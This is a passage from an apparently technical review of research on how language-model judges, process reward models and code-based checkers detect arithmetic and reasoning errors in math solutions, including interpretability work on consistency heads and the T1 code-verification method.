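Singh and colleagues also collected wrong solutions written by small language models, in which a mistake usually carries through to the answer. GPT-4o averaged 0.94 on these and 0.80 on the rule-based set, and they conclude that errors are easier to detect when they spread across several steps. However, the two averages aren't directly comparable. The rule-based set includes correct solutions, so false alarms lower its score, while the other set contains only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would score perfectly.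 On GSM8K, GPT-4o's two scores were 0.85 and 0.86. These results are weak evidence that judges notice a carried-forward error more easily than an isolated one.

Being better at solving problems did not make models better at detecting errors. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, answered hard entrance-exam problems correctly much more often than GPT-4o, but it scored 0.70 on the rule-based GSM8K set, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

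### Locating a student's first error

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested only whether LLMs could locate errors, using solutions that all contained an error. They used 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems, from a set called VtG, and 2,077 wrong solutions from PRM800K, which are longer and deal with competition problems. They call all of these student solutions, although models wrote the ones in PRM800K.

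Six models each had to name the first wrong step in a student's solution under three conditions. They received the problem and the student's solution alone, with the dataset's reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's own solution. The table shows how often each model was correct, in percent. Random guessing would be correct 18.3% of the time on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K.

| Model | VtG: no help | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected | PRM800K: no help | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected |
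|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The title overstates these results, since the best models found the first error in nearly two thirds of the VtG solutions. But they had a correct solution to compare against, and they did worse on the longer solutions in PRM800K.

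A reference solution is of limited help because the student may have solved the problem another way. In an example from the paper, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and calculates the answer directly. The two solutions share no intermediate value until the student's fourth step.

The same goes for the student who sets aside three full boxes and three loose pencils. Suppose this student writes 20 × 18 = 370 for the remaining boxes, then adds the 15 loose pencils to get 385. The reference solution reaches the correct answer, 375, but it never multiplies 20 by 18, so it has no line to compare with the wrong one. A corrected version of the student's solution would keep the student's method and write 20 × 18 = 360. The judge can then find the error by comparing the two solutions line by line.

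Srivatsa and colleagues produced the corrected version by giving the model the reference solution and the student's work and asking for as few changes as possible. The same model then used its correction to locate the error. The gain over the reference solution was largest for the weakest Llama model, at 11.8 points on VtG and 8.9 on PRM800K. GPT-4o gained 1 point on VtG and 5.7 on PRM800K. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, a Google model built for teaching, gained almost nothing, perhaps because its training had already taught it to compare a student's work with a reference.

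The method depends on the correction being right. Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 corrections by hand and found that most models' corrections were accurate at least 93% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math's were accurate only 69.6% of the time. In one case, it left the student's first error in place and then inserted contradictory values of x further down so that the solution ended at the reference answer. Judges find this kind of solution, with a wrong intermediate step and a correct final answer, the hardest to reject. The model solved the same problem correctly when given it on its own.

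Across the six models, getting the answer right was only weakly related to finding the student's mistake. Qwen2.5-Math solved 87.3% of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model, but was among the worst at locating errors in them.

Srivatsa and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a model would correctly identify the step containing the error. The most informative feature, with 17.9% of the total importance, was how closely the reference or corrected solution matched the student's wording up to the error. The position of the error was second, at 13.1%, and whether the model could solve the problem accounted for 1.1%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the classifier's nearly perfect fit (F1 of 0.996) suggests that it had partly memorized the examples.

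About 13% of the errors in VtG are calculation mistakes that a calculator could catch. Srivatsa and colleagues do not report a separate accuracy for these mistakes, but found that they made up about the same share of cases whether the step a model named was too early, correct or too late. This implies that the models located calculation mistakes about as well as mistakes in general. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to name a step that was too late, possibly because every later line is consistent with the misreading and the error becomes noticeable only when it leads to an odd result.

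### Early signs of errors that cost nothing

A judge that finds an error can still give too high a mark. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) provides some early evidence of this. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to a range of questions and then inserted errors into them, and graduate students checked that each error deserved a lower mark. The researchers counted an error as detected if the judge scored the altered answer below the original.

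Three of their categories match the pencil cases. When GPT-4-Turbo judged solutions by giving only a score, it missed 19% of 149 calculation errors, 17% of 83 numbers miscopied from the question, and 44% of 97 final-answer errors that followed correct working.

The CoT-Pass@k audit found the reverse, with judges catching wrong final answers and missing wrong numbers in the steps. The difference may be partly due to the task. A judge that scores overall quality can reasonably give high marks to a solution with sound steps and a slip in the last line, while a judge that must accept or reject the solution can't give partial credit. The calculation errors may also have been easier to notice, because a language model inserted them and could have carried the wrong value through to the answer.

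Adding a rubric with a three-point scale made the judge less sensitive. It then missed 32% of the calculation errors, 23% of the copied-number errors and 49% of the final-answer errors. With so few points on the scale, a judge may notice an error but have no deduction small enough for it. A five-point scale helped slightly.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also looked for errors that the judges had identified without deducting for them. For every altered answer that kept its original score, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to check whether the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake. Some explanations did, but most did not, so the judges' main weakness at that time was failing to detect errors.

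Judges also deducted too little when work was missing. In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. As the deletions increased, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 3.82 to 2.95 and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 3.90 to 3.29, while the reference ratings fell further, from 3.47 to 2.17. The reference ratings also came from GPT-4.1, not from a teacher, but for these it was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

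### Marks on real exam papers

*RealMath-Eval* compares judges with teachers on 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems in topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. The researchers transcribed the answers and had experts mark them. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with a marking scheme. A second marker independently scored 50 of the answers to show how far human markers disagree.

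| Marker | Mean squared error | Same mark as the expert (%) | Off by two or more marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 37.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 25.9 | 48.7 |
| Second human marker (50 answers) | 0.18 | 82.0 | 0 |

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two marks, so large disagreements count heavily. Its square root, a measure of the typical disagreement, is about 1.6 marks for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.4 for the second human marker.

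Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more marks on 64 answers. In 26 of them, it and the expert disagreed about how many marks to deduct for a mistake such as a calculation error. Gemini tended to give follow-through credit, meaning marks for later steps that are correct given the earlier mistake, where the expert gave few marks or none. In the other cases, Gemini was usually too lenient about gaps in the logic or skipped steps.

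In one trigonometry answer, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified this as a major error but still gave 11 out of 14, with full credit for the function's value at zero and its period, and partial credit for much of the rest. The expert gave 2. The student's proof was about the wrong function, but Gemini's high score is understandable because the extra factor of 2 changes neither the value at zero nor the period, and the two functions even had the same minimum on the interval in question.

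Another student had to show that a sequence was geometric and then sum a related series. The student checked only the first three terms and left the first power of 4 out of the sum. Gemini identified both errors but deducted only one mark for the missing proof and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5. In both answers, the judge located the main errors and, by the expert's standard, got only the number of marks to deduct wrong.

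Whether to use that standard is a policy choice. Many exams give follow-through credit, so a student loses marks for a mistake but not for its consequences. In the pencil problem, a marker with that policy would deduct for 24 × 18 = 442 and give full credit for 442 − 57 = 385. The marking schemes in *RealMath-Eval* are cumulative, so a student earns the marks listed at a given point only if everything up to that point is correct. The prompt included this rule, so Gemini departed from its instructions, even if some teachers would have preferred its marks.

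When the prompt required Gemini to verify the answer step by step before scoring, the share of answers on which it was off by two or more marks rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Adding two marked examples from the same problem made little difference, and Gemini and Qwen 3.5 Plus each still agreed exactly with the expert on fewer than 40% of the answers. If the judges' main problem were overlooking errors, extra checking should have helped.

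The judges did better on 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same problems, which experts marked in the same way. Gemini was off by two or more marks on 12.8% of these, compared with 28.7% of the students' answers. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 26.9%, compared with 41.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did poorly on both. Untidy presentation explains little of the gap. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a textbook style, without changing the mathematics, the marks for 88.9% of them were still off by two or more.

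One possible reason is that students make less predictable mistakes. A small language model assigned much lower probabilities to the students' faulty steps than to the models' faulty steps, and the models' errors fell into tighter groups. Almost every other test of judges and PRMs uses model-written solutions, often with errors that a model or program inserted. Those tests may underestimate how often judges and PRMs make mistakes when grading students, though their results are more relevant to grading model output.

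## How small language models check a sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of four small models as they judged one-line additions. The models mostly compared the numbers written in the solution with each other. They could work out the correct sum, but apparently too late in the computation to affect the verdict.

### One addition and three wrong versions

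Each test item was a short word problem with a solution. For example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution is that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The prompt asked whether the reasoning contained a mistake and ended with "The above reasoning is", so the model had to give its verdict in the next word, without writing out a check first.

The researchers generated the items from eight templates by varying the names, objects and numbers. Each item involved adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum, and every wrong number was another number from 10 to 19. The error could be in the result (5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples), in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples), or in both (5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples).

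These are one-step versions of the intermediate numeric error, the final-answer error and the consistent wrong answer. In a one-step solution, the result and the final answer should be the same number, so a wrong result always contradicts a correct answer. But in the pencil problem, the intermediate value of 432 and the answer of 375 are supposed to differ.

The researchers paired every faulty solution with its correct version and counted the pair as right only if the model rejected the first and accepted the second. A model that called everything valid would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%. The share of pairs each model got right, in percent, was:

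| Model | Parameters (billions) | Wrong result | Wrong final answer | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

All four models usually caught contradictions but accepted consistent errors. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12.39% of the consistent pairs right because it called most of the faulty solutions valid. Inability to add can't explain these failures, since every model completed every sum correctly when the researchers cut the text off at the equals sign, as in "5 + 8 =".

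The two Qwen models are the same size, but one has extra training in mathematics. That model caught nearly every contradiction but did worst of all on consistent errors, so the extra training does not seem to have taught it to redo the sum when it judges a solution. Phi-3's results varied widely between templates, with a standard deviation of 27 points for single errors. Seven nearly perfect templates and one at around 20% would produce a spread that large.

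### Patching activations to find the parts that matter

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. It updates these numbers in a stack of layers, 28 in the Qwen and Llama models and 32 in Phi-3. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's numbers separately. Each head and MLP adds its output, or activation, to the residual stream, so a head can use what earlier layers added but not what later layers will add.

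Activation patching tests whether one component affects the verdict. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the faulty solution, 5 + 8 = 16 and 13 apples, for which it answers "invalid", and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the correct solution, 5 + 8 = 13 and 13 apples, for which it answers "valid".
3. Run it on the correct solution again, but overwrite that one component's activation with the saved one.

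The researchers then compare the third run with the second, using the gap between the model's raw scores for "invalid" and "valid". Suppose the gap is −2 for the correct solution and +3 for the faulty one. If patching one head moves the gap from −2 to +1, that head accounts for three fifths of the difference, even though the text contains no error. If the gap stays at −2, the head plays no part in the verdict, at least by itself. (Bertolazzi and colleagues call the faulty solution the "clean" prompt, because it is the one on which the model detects an error.)

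This becomes too slow for tracing connections between components. Each connection, called an edge, carries the output of one component to a later one. The Qwen models have 84,715 possible edges at each token position and Phi-3 has about 1.6 million, and each edge would need a separate patched run, repeated over thousands of solutions.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

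effect of an edge ≈ (z_faulty − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z

Here z is the activation that the edge carries, P is the gap between the two verdict scores, and ∂P/∂z is how fast P changes with z, measured on the correct solution. Multiplying this rate by the actual change in z estimates how much patching would have changed P. The method needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, which finds these rates as it does in training. But it assumes the effect is proportional to the change in z, so it can misjudge an edge whose effect levels off or reverses as the change grows.

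Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of their estimated effect. They started with the top 100 and added 20 at a time until those edges alone reproduced between 99% and 101% of the full model's score gap. This set of edges is called a circuit. They searched for one circuit per template and kept the edges that recurred across templates. They used only pairs the model judged correctly, so the circuits describe how successful detection works.

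The circuits contained less than 0.1% of all edges. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for a wrong result had 245 edges and the circuit for a wrong final answer had 53. The 49 edges they shared alone reproduced 79% of the score gap for a wrong result and 83% for a wrong final answer. The model therefore seems to detect both errors in largely the same way. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, whose 20 shared edges reproduced about 47% of the gap.

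Most of the edges in these circuits were in the middle layers, at the digits of the final answer. A smaller group was in the higher layers at the last token, where the model produces its verdict.

### Consistency heads

Several attention heads in the circuits had an easily recognizable pattern. When a head processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it copies from there. The Qwen models read numbers digit by digit, so 13 is two tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the weights of one head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B over 5,000 solutions of each kind. The table shows how strongly the head linked the digits of the result to the matching digits of the final answer.

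| Result, then answer | Link between tens digits | Link between units digits |
|---|---|---|
| 13, then 13 | High | High |
| 16, then 13 | High | Low |
| 13, then 16 | High | Low |
| 16, then 16 | High | High |

The first and last rows are the same, so this head's signal can't help the rest of the model tell a correct solution from a consistent error. Every result and answer in the test starts with a 1, so the signal depends only on whether the units digits match, not on 5 or 8.

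Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. They found six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, all in layers 12 and 13. They also found two in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, six in Llama and five in Phi-3, in the lower and middle layers. Some other heads instead link digits that differ.

The researchers then tested whether these heads control the verdict. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on consistent errors (16, then 16) and replaced the attention patterns of its six consistency heads with patterns saved from solutions in which only the result was wrong (16, then 13). Accuracy on the consistent errors rose substantially, and it also rose in the other three models. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

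This shows that the verdict follows the heads' signal, but the patch does not make the model better at checking. It inserts a mismatch signal into a solution whose digits match, so the model rejects the solution for a contradiction that isn't there. The same patch would probably make the model reject correct solutions too. The researchers also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, which gave the heads more influence than they normally have.

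### A correct sum that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that models that can add don't use the sum when they judge a solution because they compute it too late. They searched for a second set of circuits, which compute the sum, by comparing prompts cut off at the equals sign, such as "5 + 8 =" and "3 + 9 =". Most of these circuits' edges were in higher layers, above the middle layers that contain the consistency heads.

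They also trained linear probes, one for each layer, to predict the correct sum from the residual stream. They used consistent errors, so the correct sum appeared nowhere in the text. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had already compared 16 with 16 and detected a match.

The four models do not fit this account equally well. Phi-3's middle layers already held a good deal of information about the correct sum, and Phi-3 was the best at catching consistent errors, as the account predicts. But the probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that caught the fewest.

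A second patching experiment tested the timing explanation more directly by copying the correct sum to an earlier layer, where the model could use it. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so after "5 + 8 = 1", the higher layers should hold the model's prediction for the next digit, which is 3. The researchers took the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-1.5B from layer 22 at that position and added it to layer 1 at the next position, where the solution has a 6. The middle layers then had some information about the correct digit alongside the wrong one.

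Bertolazzi and colleagues report an accuracy improvement of "around 81%" on consistent errors. They must mean percentage points, which would raise accuracy from 12.39% to about 93%. A relative increase of 81% would raise it only to about 22%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the gap as effectively closed.

The researchers concluded that the patch adds information without erasing what was there. If the added activations had simply replaced the 6 with a 3, they could have produced the same gain, because the model would have processed the solution as "13, then 16", an ordinary contradiction. But the model would also have processed a solution with a wrong result and a correct answer (16, then 13) as "13, then 13" and started to accept it. The researchers tested such solutions, and accuracy did not fall markedly.

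The patched model's 93% accuracy is far above the 60% that the unmodified model reached on plain contradictions, so the added activations may also have strengthened the error signal in some other way. The improvement was large for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3 as well, but modest for Llama. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the modest improvement to the simplicity of the method. They chose different layers for Llama, moving activations from layer 16 to layer 2.

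### What other probing studies add

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations show that its sum is about to be wrong. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, additions such as 327 + 471 and used probes to read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Gemma also splits numbers into digits, and the probes predicted only the first digit of the sum, where most of its errors occurred. The researchers chose 800 sums so that the model had answered about half of them wrong.

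In the higher layers, the activations formed clusters according to the first digit of the correct sum, and the clusters lay roughly on a circle. One of the probes used this shape. It learns two directions, w₁ and w₂, and projects an activation x onto them to get a point on a plane. It then turns the point's angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), digit = 10θ / 2π

An angle of 108 degrees, for example, corresponds to the digit 3. In the last few layers, this probe predicted Gemma's next digit with about 92% accuracy, as well as a small neural network did.

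Probes trained to predict the first digit of the correct sum did about equally well, although the model's own answer was wrong half the time. These probes do not seem to have learned to add. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan showed that other probes could read the digits of the two input numbers in layer 5, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, so a probe that could add should have been able to predict the sum from that layer. The probes could predict it only from much higher layers. The researchers conclude that the upper layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct sum.

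This supports one half of the timing explanation, since in Gemma too the correct sum becomes readable only in the later layers. It also answers a possible objection to the earlier probes. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only linear probes, so their models' middle layers could have held the correct sum in a form those probes could not read. The type of probe does matter, since one Gemma probe that tried to predict the digit as a single number on a straight line failed in every layer, while the others succeeded. But in Gemma, even a neural-network probe, which can read more complicated patterns, improved only with depth.

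The Gemma results also suggest that timing is not the whole explanation. When Gemma wrote a wrong sum, information about the correct one was present in the same late layers that produced the wrong digit, so a model can have the information at the right depth and still not use it. Probes on GPT-oss-20B, a larger model, separated sound from shuffled solutions far better than the model's verdicts did, which suggests that it also had information it did not use.

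An error detector can compare a probe for the model's answer with a probe for the correct answer and flag a sum when the two disagree. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tested this design and several variants, including a single network trained to predict whether the model was right, and most were more than 90% accurate. They then applied detectors trained only on bare sums to addition steps in GSM8K word problems, where Gemma wrote each step as an equation, and accuracy was still about 85%.

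Locating the errors helped Gemma correct only a few of them. The best detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo the calculation, Gemma corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). It left all 22 of the wrongly flagged steps unchanged under most wordings of the request. A grader could use a detector like this to choose which lines to recompute, but the detector needs the model's activations as it writes, which a judge that receives only the finished text does not have.

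Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, qualify the claim that models compute sums in their higher layers. They found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to ten or more. Different heads handle carries of different lengths, and the models struggle with long additions because none of these heads covers the whole number. Part of the addition therefore takes place in the same region as the checking. This is compatible with the probe results, which concern where the finished sum becomes readable, but computing and checking may be less separate in longer sums.

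There is less evidence from large reasoning models. The LessWrong post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* describes a direction in the layer 20 activations of DeepSeek-R1 that separates corrupted math problems from clean ones. It also describes fixing the value along this direction while the model wrote its reasoning, to make the model behave as if the problem were corrupted or clean, and trying this on problems outside mathematics. Such an error signal could come from a recomputed result, which would be a check of the arithmetic, or from a contradiction in the text, which would be closer to a consistency head. The direction alone does not show which.

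### From one-word verdicts to judges that reason

The four models in *The Validation Gap* had to give a one-word verdict, but a judge that reasons first can write "5 + 8 = 13" before it decides. The 13 is then part of the text, so the judge can use it from the first layer on. Writing out the sum has the same effect as copying layer 22 into layer 1. The timing explanation therefore can't apply directly to reasoning judges, even if their internal circuits resemble those of the small models.

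Whether such a judge catches the error may depend on whether it recomputes the line. If it does, consistency heads could help it detect that its own 13 differs from the solution's 16. If it only reads the line, it may just compare the numbers in the solution with each other, and 16 matches 16. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why large judges often pass consistent wrong answers. One way to test it would be to give a larger model the same one-line additions with and without written reasoning, then check whether its errors on consistent answers disappear when it recomputes the sum.

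Process reward models (PRMs) resemble the small models more closely, because most of them score a step without writing anything first. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM belongs to the same Qwen2.5-Math family as the model that caught 99% of contradictions and 3.4% of consistent errors. But PRMs are trained on labeled wrong steps, which may change how they check a step. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not examine reward models.

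Even if consistency heads work the same way in larger graders, they would help little with an intermediate numerical error in a longer solution. A head that compares a result with the final answer can catch "5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples" because the two numbers should match. The result in "24 × 18 = 442" should not match the final answer of 375, so comparing them cannot expose the error. A head could catch it only by comparing 442 with a later line that uses the correct value, such as "432 − 57 = 375". The edits in the CoT-Pass@k audit could leave such contradictions in place, and its judges still accepted the edited solutions as often as the originals. The study of one-line additions does not show whether consistency heads compare numbers in the middle of a solution.

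The simplicity of the sums is another limit. Only 45 ordered pairs of single digits add up to 10 or more, and a model could have memorized all of them. A small model that has to judge 24 × 18 = 442 in one word may not have the correct product in any layer, so there would be nothing to copy from layer 22 to layer 1. Its inability to compute the product without writing it out would then matter more than the gap between computing and checking.

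Bertolazzi and colleagues also narrowed the range of models their explanation covers. In an earlier version of the paper, they offered the separation of computing from checking as a reason why "current LLMs" miss simple arithmetic errors. They changed this to "smaller-sized LLMs" in the version published in November 2025.

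## Recomputing the arithmetic with code

A Python interpreter multiplies 24 by 18 correctly every time, so a grader that uses one for arithmetic no longer depends on what a language model can work out before giving a verdict. But something still has to turn the written solution into a program, and that step determines which errors the check can catch. In the pencil problem, a program exposes the intermediate numeric error if it multiplies 24 by 18 and compares the result with 442, but not if it only solves the problem and compares its answer with 375.

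### How T1 filters solutions

Kang and colleagues designed T1 for models with a billion parameters or fewer, which often fail to check their own solutions. It works in four steps:

1. A small model writes up to 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on programs by GPT-4o mini, reads the question and one solution. It writes a short Python program that should print True if the solution is correct and False otherwise. It does this four times per solution.
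3. An interpreter runs the programs. The solution passes if at least one of them prints True.
4. A reward model scores the solutions that passed.

The selection rule multiplies the reward model's score r, as in ordinary best-of-N sampling, by f, which is 1 if the solution passed the code check and 0 if it failed:

y* = the y among y₁, …, y_N that maximises f(x, y) × r(x, y)

Suppose one solution to the pencil problem ends in the wrong answer, 385, and scores 0.9, while another ends in the correct answer, 375, and scores 0.6. The wrong solution wins on scores alone. If it fails the code check, its product is 0 and the correct solution wins with 0.6. In the experiments, the researchers also added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

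T1 grew out of a test in which Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B calculations to check. Each calculation added and subtracted three to ten three-digit numbers and came with a stated result. For each length, 500 results were right and 500 were wrong by no more than 5%. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell sharply as the calculations got longer, while a 3B model's accuracy stayed stable. When the 1B model wrote a program instead, it regained most of the lost accuracy. Changing 432 to 442 is an error of 2.3%, within the test's 5% limit, so this test is T1's most direct evidence that code helps with small numerical errors.

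Kang and colleagues also argue theoretically that a model that checks a + b = c from memory, for all numbers below M, has to store an amount of information that grows with M³, because there are about that many combinations of a, b and c. A model with a calculator doesn't have to store any of it. They present this as an illustration, and it applies only loosely, since a model that has learned to add column by column doesn't need to memorize the combinations either.

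### What the filter added

The main tests used MATH500 and GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each small model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The generative verifier, which writes out a check before scoring, was a fine-tuned copy of the same small model.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Test | Majority vote | Generative verifier | Verifier and code check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
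| SmolLM2 360M | MATH500 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MATH500 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| SmolLM2 360M | GSM8K | 28.5 | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 61.7 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

The code check helped in every row. With a PRM in place of the generative verifier, the 1B model reached 53.2% on MATH500, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison slightly favors the 1B model, which had 64 attempts at each problem while the 8B model had one. With a single attempt, the 1B model solved 27.0%. The comparison between verifiers is fairer because both chose among solutions by the same generator. On MATH500, a 1B generative verifier with the code check beat an 8B generative verifier without it.

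Two further tests suggest that the gain came from the code and not from checking twice. When Kang and colleagues replaced the code check with a second round of generative verification, the 1B model solved 46.0% of MATH500, barely more than the 45.4% it solved with one round. With the code check and no reward model, it solved 52.4%, compared with 47.4% with the PRM alone. Using both raised the result to 53.2%, less than a point above the code check alone.

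Results improved clearly in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability but got worse in geometry, perhaps because figures are hard to represent in a short program. They also improved at difficulty levels 2 to 4 but fell at level 5, the hardest, where the small model has to write correct programs for problems it can rarely solve.

### Cost and wrongly rejected solutions

On the MATH benchmark, the 1B model used an average of 574 tokens to write a solution, 4,431 to verify it with the generative verifier and 611 to write the checking code. The code therefore increased the tokens used for verification by a factor of (4,431 + 611) / 4,431 = 1.14, which Kang and colleagues describe as equivalent to a verifier 1.14 times larger. The gain on MATH500 remained after they allowed for this. A PRM generates no text, so adding the code check to one roughly doubles the total number of tokens.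 At small compute budgets, using the PRM alone to choose among more solutions worked better than adding the code check, which did better only at larger budgets.

The filter also rejects some correct solutions. For the 1B generative verifier on MATH500, adding the code check raised precision from 0.615 to 0.767 but lowered recall, the share of correct solutions accepted, from 0.776 to 0.743. Combined with the reported accuracies, these figures imply that the share of wrong solutions accepted fell from about 18% to 8%.

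For best-of-N sampling this is a good trade. Kang and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which half of all solutions are correct, the verifier accepts a correct solution with probability q, and it rejects a wrong one with probability p. As N grows, the probability of picking a correct solution approaches

q / (q + 1 − p).

With the figures above, this limit is 0.81 without the code check and 0.90 with it. Rejecting a few correct solutions does little harm when other correct ones remain. But when a grader marks a single student's work, each false rejection gives that student a wrong mark.

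For example, one wrongly rejected solution answers a problem that defines a & b = √(ab + a) / √(ab − b) and asks for 9 & 2. The solution correctly gets 3√3/4, and the generative verifier accepted it. But when the program computed the same quantity and compared it with 3√3/4, it printed False. Kang and colleagues attribute this to equal expressions having different forms, but the cause seems to be rounding. Python's division turned 27/16 into the decimal 1.6875, so the program tested whether a rounded decimal was exactly equal to an expression with a square root. The model had been instructed to allow a tolerance when comparing decimals, but it did not.

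Kang and colleagues also compared the small models' verdicts with those of the programs GPT-4o mini wrote. When the 1B model's program rejected a solution, GPT-4o mini's program agreed 87% of the time, but the 1B model failed to reject 31% of the solutions that GPT-4o mini's programs rejected. Because a rejection counts as the positive result, the 31% measures missed errors, not false rejections as Kang and colleagues interpret it. The false rejections are among the 13% of the 1B model's rejections that GPT-4o mini's programs did not share. GPT-4o mini's programs can also be wrong, so neither figure is a true error rate.

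### Three checks on the pencil problem

In T1's main success case, half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37, but the solution doubles x + 37 to get 2x + 374 instead of 2x + 74 and ends with x = 383. The generative verifier approved every step. The program solved the original equation, got 83, and rejected the solution without checking the line with the mistake. The program for 9 & 2 also worked from the question and compared only the final result. A check like this would miss an intermediate numeric error if the final answer were still correct, and T1's results would not reveal the miss because they count correct final answers.

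There are at least three different things a program can check, and each covers a different set of errors.

The first method is to recompute each written equation. Given "24 × 18 = 442", the program calculates 432 and flags the equation as false. It doesn't have to interpret the question.

The second is to solve the problem again from the question. The program computes 24 × 18 − 57 = 375 and compares this with the stated answer, without checking the steps.

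The third is to trace every number in the solution to its source, which must be the question or an earlier line. The 24, 18 and 57 come from the question, 432 comes from the multiplication, and 375 comes from the subtraction. Tracing does not redo the arithmetic, so a miscalculated result still counts as having a source.

The table applies these checks to the five faulty versions.

| Version | Recompute equations | Solve again | Trace numbers |
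|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate numeric error | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Final-answer error | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Consistent wrong answer | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Carried-forward error | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Copied-number error | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Recomputing the equations catches arithmetic errors, and solving the problem again catches wrong final answers. Tracing each number back to its source catches the copied-number error without solving the problem, because 16 does not appear in the question.

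Recomputing and tracing together catch all five versions, and neither requires the grader to solve the problem. Each would also catch the kind of edit in the CoT-Pass@k audit, where one line has 442 and the next still uses 432. Recomputing would show that the first line is a false equation, and tracing would show that the 432 has no source. Neither can catch a wrong method. If a solution adds the 57 pencils instead of subtracting them, 432 + 57 = 489, its equations are true and its numbers all have a source, so the grader can find the error only by solving the problem again.

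Solving the problem again can repeat the original mistake. In T1, the same small model writes both the solution and the program. If it misreads "gives away" as "receives" in the solution, it may well do the same in the program, and the check then confirms the wrong answer.

Tracing numbers by value can also miss errors. In a problem from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), one quantity is 7 more than a second quantity, but the solution adds 7 to a third. The second and third quantities both happen to be 0, so all the equations are true and every later value, including the final answer, is right. The checker caught the mistake because it tracked what each symbol stood for as well as its value. It could do this because the solutions define every quantity in a fixed format, which ordinary worked solutions don't. *AgentV-RL* (2026) instead prompts a language model to do this kind of tracing,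 from the final result back to the question. This method handles free-form text but lacks the certainty of a program.

### Equation checking in practice

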